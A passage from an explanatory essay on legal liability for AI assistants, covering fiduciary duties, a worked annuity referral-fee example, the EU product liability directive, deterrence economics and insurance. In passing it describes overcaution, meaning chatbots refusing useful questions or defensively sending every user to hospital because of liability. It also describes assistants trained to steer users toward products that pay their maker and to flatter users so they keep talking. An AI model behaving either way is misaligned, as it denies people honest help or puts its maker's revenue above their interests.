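Balkin has since worked with Ian Ayres on a broader problem. Many legal rules depend on what a defendant knew or intended, so if AI systems have no intentions, a company might avoid liability by using software instead of employees. OpenAI makes this kind of argument against two of Nippon Life's claims.

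In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose judging AI systems, which lack intentions, by objective standards. These compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, as negligence law already does. They would also let courts presume that an AI system intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies that design or use the system would be responsible, and could not reduce their duty by replacing a human with software. Where that human would have been a fiduciary, the company would owe clients the highest standard of care.

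Ayres and Balkin see no good reason to ask about an AI system's state of mind. American law requires a public figure who sues for defamation to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because a stricter rule would deter people from legitimate speech. Software has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened, but a company worried about liability might make its chatbot refuse useful questions. A reasonableness standard, which Ayres and Balkin prefer to automatic liability, reduces this risk but does not remove it.

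Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to describe AI conduct as intentional. They cite experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in their goals and developed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when the law should treat such conduct as intentional, without making the AI a legal person. The disagreement matters less for claims of disloyalty than for Nippon's claims, because a client can show disloyalty by pointing to the conflict of interest itself, without proving that anybody meant to give slanted advice.

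Marks accepts objective standards but points out that Ayres and Balkin explain how to judge an AI system that performs a fiduciary's functions without explaining how to tell when a system is performing them.

### What the duty would require in practice

A company with a duty of loyalty could not let its assistant steer users towards its own products or those of its commercial partners at the users' expense. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a travel agent that books an affiliated hotel without mentioning a cheaper one with better reviews. They note that Amazon does not tell customers how its shopping agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives.

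The duty of loyalty would also limit how companies train assistants to keep people talking. Lange sees no conflict in training on evidence that users benefit. Training on satisfaction ratings is riskier because people often rate agreement highly. A company becomes disloyal if it knows this but leaves the problem alone to avoid losing users. Training for retention or revenue is a direct conflict of interest, which the company must eliminate if it can. Otherwise, it must stop the conflict from affecting the advice, for example by separating the staff responsible for retention from those who set training goals. If that fails, it must stop the activity.

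The middle option may be difficult for AI companies. A firm can remove an adviser's commission and keep the advice because the two are separate, but a company that trains a model to retain users cannot simply remove that influence from the model's answers. A subscription without advertising would not eliminate flattery either, because flattery can arise whenever human raters reward agreeable replies.

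The duty of care would depend on what the system was built to do and what could go wrong. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require an agent to get the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions, because mistakes in them are severe and hard to reverse. They would not require consent for every action, because asking every time would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

If an assistant could not answer a question competently, the company would have to make it decline or refer the user to someone who could. ChatGPT mentioned a "skilled provider" to Winters only in passing, which would not meet this standard.

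Lange argues that a developer also breaches the duty of care if it could detect a harmful pattern across many conversations but does not look, even if it could not have prevented the harm. A user who describes getting weaker for five weeks, as Winters did, may not notice the pattern that a monitoring system could detect. But such monitoring requires the company to observe its users more closely, as Lange acknowledges, and that is in tension with confidentiality.

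A duty of confidentiality would let the company use what people told it when answering them, but not to sell advertising or train models without their informed consent. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes exceptions for extraordinary circumstances such as criminal investigations. The duty would have stopped OpenAI from exploiting the letter that Dela Torre uploaded, but it would not have made ChatGPT a lawyer or guaranteed that a court would treat the letter as privileged.

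### A referral fee for an irrevocable annuity

Suppose 1,000 retired people ask an assistant whether to spend $100,000 on a lifetime annuity that they cannot cancel or resell. If they all bought it, 400 of them would each gain $10,000 and the other 600 would each lose $20,000. The insurer pays the assistant's maker $3,000 per sale.

Without the fee, the assistant would recommend the annuity to the 400 people it suits and, by mistake, to 30 people it doesn't. After the company trains the assistant to increase sales, it recommends the annuity to another 150 people who should not buy it. Everyone follows the advice unless one of the safeguards below changes their mind.

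| Rule | Buyers it suits | Buyers it does not suit | Net benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fee is secret | 400 | 180 | $0.4 million |
| The company discloses the fee, which puts off a fifth of all buyers | 320 | 144 | $0.32 million |
| Users must consent after seeing a comparison with keeping their money, which puts off 5% of suitable buyers and half of the others | 380 | 90 | $2 million |
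| The law bans the fee | 400 | 30 | $3.4 million |

Disclosure does slightly worse than secrecy here because users learn that the assistant has a conflict of interest but not whether the advice is wrong for them, so it deters people the purchase would suit as well as those it wouldn't. Erickson would have the assistant disclose its conflicts and refuse to answer if a conflict was harmful enough. Genasci Smith and colleagues also want disclosure, but think it works only for people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and another source of advice.

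Consent can work better if it comes with information that helps people judge the product. But American investment advisers can keep a conflict of interest if the client gives informed consent, and this is harder to defend for an irrevocable product such as an annuity. A client who understands the conflict only after buying can dismiss the adviser but will still have the annuity.

A flat ban prevents all the steering but not the 30 honest mistakes. Its main risk is that the company stops answering such questions once it can't earn $1.74 million from them. In this example, the ban would still be better than consent unless more than 41% of users lost access. A loss that large seems less likely than with human advisers, because a chatbot's answers cost very little to produce. Marks would have the duty of loyalty bar kickbacks. Lange's rule would also bar them, because the company can eliminate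 a referral fee.

Warner's draft is more permissive. It might allow referral payments as long as the agent did not put its own interests ahead of the user's. A regulator would have to detect the extra 150 recommendations to enforce that condition. This flexibility may be worth the effort for cheap or returnable goods, but a ban is simpler and safer for an annuity that the buyer cannot return.

### Making the company give up its profits

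A fiduciary who profits from a conflict of interest may have to hand over the profit even if the client lost nothing. Lange gives the example of a trustee who puts trust money into a business from which she benefits. She breaches her duty even if the investment does well, because she made the decision under a conflict.

*FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014) shows how the remedy works in English law. An agent negotiated the purchase of a hotel in Monte Carlo for a group of investors while taking a €10 million commission from the seller. The UK Supreme Court held that the agent held the commission on trust for the investors. Other creditors have no claim to money held on trust, so a trust can help clients if a firm becomes insolvent, as many of the British Steel advisers did. But the clients must be able to trace the money.

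Damages alone might not deter the company that sold annuities. Its steering cost 150 buyers $3 million, but most of them would never find out why the assistant had recommended the product. If only 15 sued successfully, the company would pay $300,000 and keep a $150,000 profit on those 150 sales. If it had to give up every referral fee, it would lose $1.74 million, including the fees from buyers who were happy with their annuities.

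Someone who lost $20,000 would be better off claiming damages than recovering a $3,000 fee, which would leave them $17,000 short. English claimants generally have to choose between the two remedies.

A regulator would probably have to bring many of these cases. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, because users cannot see that an agent has steered them and usually lose too little to sue. Someone steered into an irrevocable annuity may have enough money at stake to justify a lawsuit, but the steering is just as hard to see. Warner's draft would have the Federal Trade Commission treat each affected user as a separate violation.

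A company that pays for disloyal advice could also be liable. Solove cites *Hammonds v. Aetna* (1965), in which a court held an insurer responsible for inducing a doctor to breach a patient's confidence. An insurer that knowingly paid for slanted recommendations might face a similar claim.

Making a company give up its profits works less well against flattery or designs that prolong conversations. A referral fee comes from a particular sale, but it is hard to tell how much of a monthly subscription the company earned by telling Winters that he was "incredibly brave". A court order to change the AI's training would be more useful against that kind of disloyalty.

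### Loyalty to users and duties to others

Critics object that an AI system is a tool and can no more be loyal than a hammer can. Erickson replies that the company can bear the duty, and that AI differs from a hammer because people ask it for advice on every part of their lives. Li (2024), in *Artificial Fiduciaries*, would go further and assign fiduciary responsibilities to AI systems themselves. This would make the duty hard to enforce, because software has no money to pay a judgment.

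A proposal to place the duty on a company has to specify which company. *AI Agents are not ready* notes that trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all influence what an agent does. Lange argues that each company should owe the duties that match what it controls. The developer would be responsible if it trained a model to favour certain annuities, and a bank would be responsible if it instructed the model to favour them.

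A more serious objection is that loyalty to one person can harm another. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI agents will increasingly be able to do things for their users that would be illegal if a human did them. The law already limits what human fiduciaries may do for their clients. A lawyer must be loyal to a client but may not file frivolous motions, so a company that owed Dela Torre the same loyalty would have had no duty to help her file dozens of them.

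Conflicts between users are harder to resolve. A law firm that represents a husband in a divorce must normally turn away his wife, but both spouses may ask the same AI assistant how to divide the house. The company could keep their conversations separate and give each honest advice, but it could not promise either the undivided loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. Lange leaves this problem for later work.

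The duty could also make assistants overprotective. Erickson thinks a fiduciary assistant should warn a user about vaping but still answer questions about it, since a fiduciary is an advisor and not a moral authority. How far it should intervene would depend on how severe and likely the harm was, and whether it affected other people. If the bus driver wants to give up his pension after the chatbot has explained what he would lose, the decision is his. If an assistant refused to discuss the transfer, he might turn to a less careful one.

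### Honest mistakes and nominal supervision

A duty of loyalty does not prevent honest mistakes. The AI advisor that told the woman to rest her eyes had nothing to gain from her staying at home. A duty of care would help her only if the company had been careless in building, testing or monitoring the system. In the annuity example, banning the fee still leaves 30 people with losses of $600,000, and they might have no claim if the company had taken reasonable care.

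The AI AGENT Act also does not allocate losses like the one in Davis Wright Tremaine's example, in which an agent told to "book a good hotel in New York" chooses a far more expensive one than the user expected. Warner's draft would have the Federal Trade Commission develop proposals on genuine mistakes by agents, but only to prevent harm to businesses and the government.

Firms may respond by putting a licensed professional in charge of the AI. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) describes a "supervision paradox", in which one human adviser nominally supervises 10,000 clients whose accounts an AI system manages. If the adviser works 1,800 hours a year, each client gets less than 11 minutes a year. If the AI makes one recommendation per client each week, the adviser has about 12 seconds to review each one. By comparison, the steelworker John's adviser recommended a transfer after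 two 20-minute meetings.

Such a supervisor gives clients someone to sue but little protection from bad advice. The arrangement may also benefit the firm, which can blame the supervisor for missing a mistake that nobody could have found in 12 seconds. Ayres and Balkin's rule would prevent the firm from reducing its own duty in this way. ZwillGen suggests extending fiduciary duties to the developer too, as American pension law does to service providers that control a plan's assets, even if they have no direct relationship with its members.

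Imposing the duty on more companies would not by itself make supervision work. Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring and enforcement may fail when AI agents make decisions that people cannot interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. A firm could still use its adviser's time better by having the adviser review only recommendations about decisions that clients cannot easily reverse. If these are 1% of the total, the adviser would have 5,200 to review each year and could spend about 20 minutes on each before the client acts. The firm would have to identify those cases reliably, and the remaining 99% would depend on automated checks.

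## European product liability for software, and whether liability deters harm

A company that owed its users a fiduciary duty might still pay nothing for an honest mistake if it had taken reasonable care, but under strict liability it would have to pay if the mistake made its product defective. The European Union has made manufacturers strictly liable since 1985, though it was unclear whether the rule covered software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes clear that it does for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

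### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines a product as any movable item and expressly includes software. Its recitals, which explain the purpose of the articles, add that this applies whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud. The directive also covers software, such as a chatbot, that a company supplies free of charge as part of its business. Open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

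The manufacturer is liable, and so is any company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the product. If a German bank offered an American model under its own brand, a customer could sue the bank, and also the developer if the model was the defective component. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable too.

Chatbots released before 9 December remain under the 1985 rules until their makers substantially modify them. Where no specific safety law sets another threshold, an update is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and alters or increases the danger. A company could argue that it had foreseen a more capable model. This argument should matter less each year because companies replace their models so often.

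### The test of defect

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. The court considers what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the claimant expected. The court also considers how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and whether the product can learn after its release.

The recitals make several common defences difficult for a chatbot maker. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable, so a company that knows millions of people ask its chatbot about their health cannot rely on terms of use that tell them not to. Warnings do not make a defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. If a product's sole purpose is to prevent harm, as with a smoke alarm, its failure to do so counts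 towards a finding of defect. This could apply to an app that missed a medical emergency after its maker promised it would spot them.

The directive does not specify what error rate is acceptable. Suppose a chatbot misses one detached retina in 50 and a nurse on a telephone helpline misses one in 30. A court could reasonably find that the chatbot was safe enough, even though its error blinded the claimant. The later release of a better model would not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

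A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This rule could be powerful against AI companies, because every user of a model has the same product. But a model that handles eye symptoms badly may handle chest pain well, so the first judgment would probably help only people with similar symptoms.

### How a claimant would prove the case

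Suppose the woman with the shadow in her eye lives in Munich and used a chatbot released in January 2027. Her claim would go roughly as follows:

1. She gives the court her transcript and medical records. If these make her claim plausible, the court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests on eye symptoms and earlier complaints. The order must be proportionate and the court can protect trade secrets, but the company may have to compile the evidence in a form she can understand.
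2. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. It also does so if she proves an obvious malfunction, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
3. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause such injuries.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical or scientific complexity, she need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works.

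The company can rebut each presumption, for example by showing that her retina was beyond repair before she asked, or that she would have stayed at home anyway. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the company controlled the product. That defence would be weak here, since researchers have published evidence that chatbots underestimate emergencies. The court may reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault.

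The company's terms of use cannot exclude or limit this liability, so a cap like the one in OpenAI's terms would have no effect on her claim. She would have three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible.

### Losses outside the directive

Under the directive, people can claim compensation only for death or injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Claimants can recover financial losses only if they result from one of these kinds of damage, as when an injury causes lost wages.

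| What goes wrong | Can the user claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The woman loses her sight after advice to wait | Yes, including lost income, if the chatbot's answer counts as part of the product |
| An AI agent deletes a user's only copies of family photographs | Yes, for the cost of restoring them |
| The bus driver gives up his pension | No |
| The man misses his immigration appeal | No |

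The third row excludes most bad financial advice, and the fourth most bad legal advice. If losing the pension made the driver clinically depressed, he might try to claim for that illness and the wages it cost him. He still could not claim for the pension, because the illness would not have caused that loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise reports that companies selling AI agents under their own brand are strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money. It also reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by an AI agent.

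These exclusions do not prevent claims under other laws, such as contract or negligence. But the driver gets none of the directive's help with proof, even though a model's error is equally hard to prove whether it causes the loss of a pension or an eye.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is information

Even the woman's claim could fail at the start, because under the recitals, information such as the contents of e-books and media files is not a product. The company could argue that its chatbot worked perfectly as software and that only the text it supplied was wrong.

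Its best precedent would be the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). In 2016 an Austrian newspaper, the *Kronen-Zeitung*, recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a severe skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not defective under the 1985 directive, because the advice was a service that the newspaper only conveyed, and it did not concern how the newspaper itself was presented or used. The reader therefore could not use the directive against the publisher, though she might still have a claim based on fault.

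Scholars have debated the reasoning more than the result. A case note in the European Review of Private Law, *Product Liability for Information products?*, calls the result correct but does not accept all the arguments for it.

The argument for treating a chatbot differently is that its advice has the link to the product that the Court found missing in *Krone*. A newspaper would be the same product with another columnist, but a chatbot's purpose is to give answers, and those answers depend on how the company trained and tested it. The recitals also describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", and a chatbot executes by generating answers. They treat the live traffic data in a navigation system as a component of the product, even though that data is information.

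On the other hand, the woman was injured because she read a sentence and acted on it, just as the reader was. If a printed sentence cannot be a defective product, it seems odd that the same sentence should become one on a screen. The American court in the mushroom encyclopedia case distinguished ideas from technical tools, and a chatbot has some features of both.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about rheumatic pain. If the chatbot accurately quotes the Austrian article, the mistake is the newspaper's, and the answer looks like information. If the article instead gives "minutes" and the chatbot changes it to "hours", the software has introduced the error. The woman's case is closer to this second example, because the chatbot took her symptoms and produced a recommendation that nobody had written before. This seems the better reading of the directive, but only the Court of Justice can settle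 the question, and a suitable case could take years to reach it.

### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Each country has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many are behind. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

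Germany's parliament passed its law in the week of 8 October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria, where the horseradish case began, consulted on a draft until 12 November, but no government bill had reached parliament by 4 December. Northern Ireland must also apply the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, but the rest of the UK need not.

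A directive generally cannot impose duties on a private company until a country passes a law to apply it. If a country misses the deadline, people injured there may therefore have to rely on its old rules, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or seek compensation from the state for the delay.

Countries may make the rules stricter or more lenient only where the directive allows it. They may remove the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude that defence. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for difficult cases, although the directive does not clearly permit this change.

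In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people bring claims outside product liability, under national rules based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. Each country would still have decided which losses to compensate. In France, where courts compensate pure economic loss more readily than in Germany, the directive might therefore have helped someone like the bus driver, but he would still have had to prove fault.

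The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the European Parliament's debate on 22 October 2026 over reviving it. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Commission takes a similar view of the risks from AI agents. The AI Act may prevent some harm, but it gives injured people no right to compensation, so a regulator's fine would not replace the driver's pension.

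### Shavell's argument about deterrence

Compensation cannot undo an irreversible decision, so liability would do more to protect the woman's eyesight if it made companies more careful before anyone was hurt. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explains when liability has this effect.

In its simplest form, a company can spend c on a precaution that reduces the probability of an accident by d. If the accident would cause harm h, the precaution is worthwhile for society when

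dh > c.

The company makes a different calculation. It cannot pay more than its assets, A, and some victims never sue or cannot prove their case. If victims succeed in claiming only a share q of the harm, the precaution saves the company money when

d × min(qh, A) > c.

Suppose an error in a medical chatbot would cause €100 million of harm, and extra testing would cost €100,000 and reduce its probability from 1% to 0.5%. The testing would prevent €500,000 of expected harm, so the company ought to do it.

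| The company's position | Expected payments it avoids by testing | Does testing save it money? |
|---|---|---|
| It would pay for all the harm | €500,000 | Yes |
| It is a start-up with assets of €5 million | €25,000 | No |
| It is rich, but victims recover only a tenth of the harm | €50,000 | No |
| The law excludes this kind of loss | €0 | No |

A court could correct the incentive in the third case by multiplying damages by ten, but the directive provides only for compensation. Higher damages would not change the start-up's decision, since it could not pay them. A company may still test its chatbot to protect its reputation, but this incentive works only if customers find out about the errors.

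Shavell argued that liability works better than safety rules imposed in advance if companies know more about the risks than regulators do. Liability also usually costs less to run, because courts act only after harm. Rules work better if companies could not pay for the harm or would often avoid being sued. He concluded that the best policy would usually combine the two.

AI companies know far more about their systems than regulators do, which favours liability. But the makers of small medical apps may have few assets, and the damages from one error repeated to thousands of users could exceed even a large company's insurance. Users may also never learn that the advice was wrong, which is one reason so few of the steelworkers complained.

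Medical malpractice has the same problem. Localio and colleagues (1991) compared hospital records from New York with malpractice claims. Of 280 patients the reviewers judged to have been injured by negligence, only eight had filed a claim.

### Evidence from medical malpractice

If liability makes doctors more careful, patients should do worse when the threat of a lawsuit falls. Researchers can test this in the United States, where many states have capped damages or made it harder to sue. Studies typically compare how patients' outcomes changed in those states with how they changed in states that kept their laws. Others compare areas that differ in how many claims doctors face or how much they pay for malpractice insurance.

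Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 such studies in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*. Some studies measured several outcomes, so they appear in more than one row.

| Outcome | Studies | No association with liability | Some evidence of an association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of obstetric care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
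| Other measures, such as safety indicators | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Most of the studies found no sign that more liability led to better care. They mainly show what happens when the threat of lawsuits grows or shrinks somewhat, so they may be of little use in predicting what would happen if nobody could sue. Deaths are also a crude measure of care, because most hospital deaths have nothing to do with negligence.

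*The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) used a more sensitive measure, counting complications that hospitals can often prevent, such as infections and objects left inside patients. It studied five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. Patient safety generally worsened in those states compared with states without new caps. This is the best evidence that liability deters careless treatment, though it comes from a single wave of reforms.

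Liability could fail to improve care because a doctor's insurer normally pays the damages. Premiums depend much more on specialty and location than on the doctor's own record, so a careful surgeon may pay almost the same as a careless one in the same area.

Lawsuits can also improve safety by providing information. In the mid-1980s, American anaesthetists began to pool and study closed malpractice claims, and found that many deaths resulted from breathing problems that monitors could have detected. The profession adopted monitoring standards, and deaths under anaesthesia fell. Equipment was improving anyway, so the study of claims explains only part of the decline. AI companies could learn from claims in a similar way, though confidential settlements would prevent them from learning from each other's cases.

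### Defensive medicine and overcautious chatbots

A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a test or admit a patient mainly for self-protection. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied elderly Americans treated for heart disease. Reforms that directly reduced liability, such as caps on damages, cut hospital spending by 5% to 9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications.

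The American military provided a test closer to abolishing liability. Active-duty soldiers could not sue over their treatment in military hospitals, but family members treated there could, and so could soldiers treated in civilian hospitals. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used these differences, along with closures of military hospitals that pushed soldiers into civilian care, to estimate the effect of immunity from lawsuits. Immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

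Chatbot makers would have an even stronger incentive to be defensive. Under the directive, a company may have to pay if its chatbot wrongly tells someone to stay at home. If the chatbot wrongly sends someone to hospital, the user usually loses only an evening and the cost of the journey, and the company owes nothing for either. Refusing to answer is also safer for the company. The cheapest response to the new rules could therefore be to send everyone with an eye complaint to hospital. This would help the woman with the detached retina, but she would wait longer to be seen because people with tired eyes would be in the queue ahead of her.

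Liability can also affect companies that supply others. When jaw implants failed in the United States, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in them, because the implant maker was bankrupt. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped supplying the permanent implant market. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that innovation in implants fell substantially compared with other medical devices. The directive lets injured people sue the maker of a defective component, so a foundation model's developer could similarly stop medical start-ups from using its model. That might remove some dangerous apps, but it would also remove good ones.

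### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance could cover harm that companies cannot pay for, and higher premiums for careless companies would restore their incentive to be careful. But in 2025 many insurers tried to avoid covering AI losses. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. An investment adviser whose policy had that exclusion could be uninsured for any recommendation that involved AI. In November the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time.

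Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. The exclusions apply to general liability policies, which many businesses rely on when they injure a customer. One version excludes bodily injury and property damage, the two main kinds of harm that the European directive compensates.

The insurers worry most that many claims could have the same cause. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI mistake that produced 10,000 losses at once.

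Other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that pays legal costs and damages if an AI tool performs worse than the insurer initially expected. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for example, the policy could pay. A user harmed while accuracy was still 95% might not benefit, even if the chatbot's error blinded them.

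The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, launched in July 2025 and combines insurance with a safety standard and audits. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced in February 2026 that it had obtained this kind of insurance. This approach comes closest to giving companies a reason to test before release, as long as the audits cover rare and severe errors and the premiums depend on the results.

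The largest developers have too little insurance for a disaster. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. That would compensate 150 badly injured users at $2 million each. OpenAI would have to pay any claims beyond that itself, and had considered setting aside investors' money to do so.

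Reed Smith advises companies to check their insurance policies against the directive, particularly the coverage for software, lost data and psychological injury. The directive does not require companies to buy insurance. If a company is insolvent, a country may compensate the company's victims from a special fund, preferably without using public money, but the directive does not require any country to create one.
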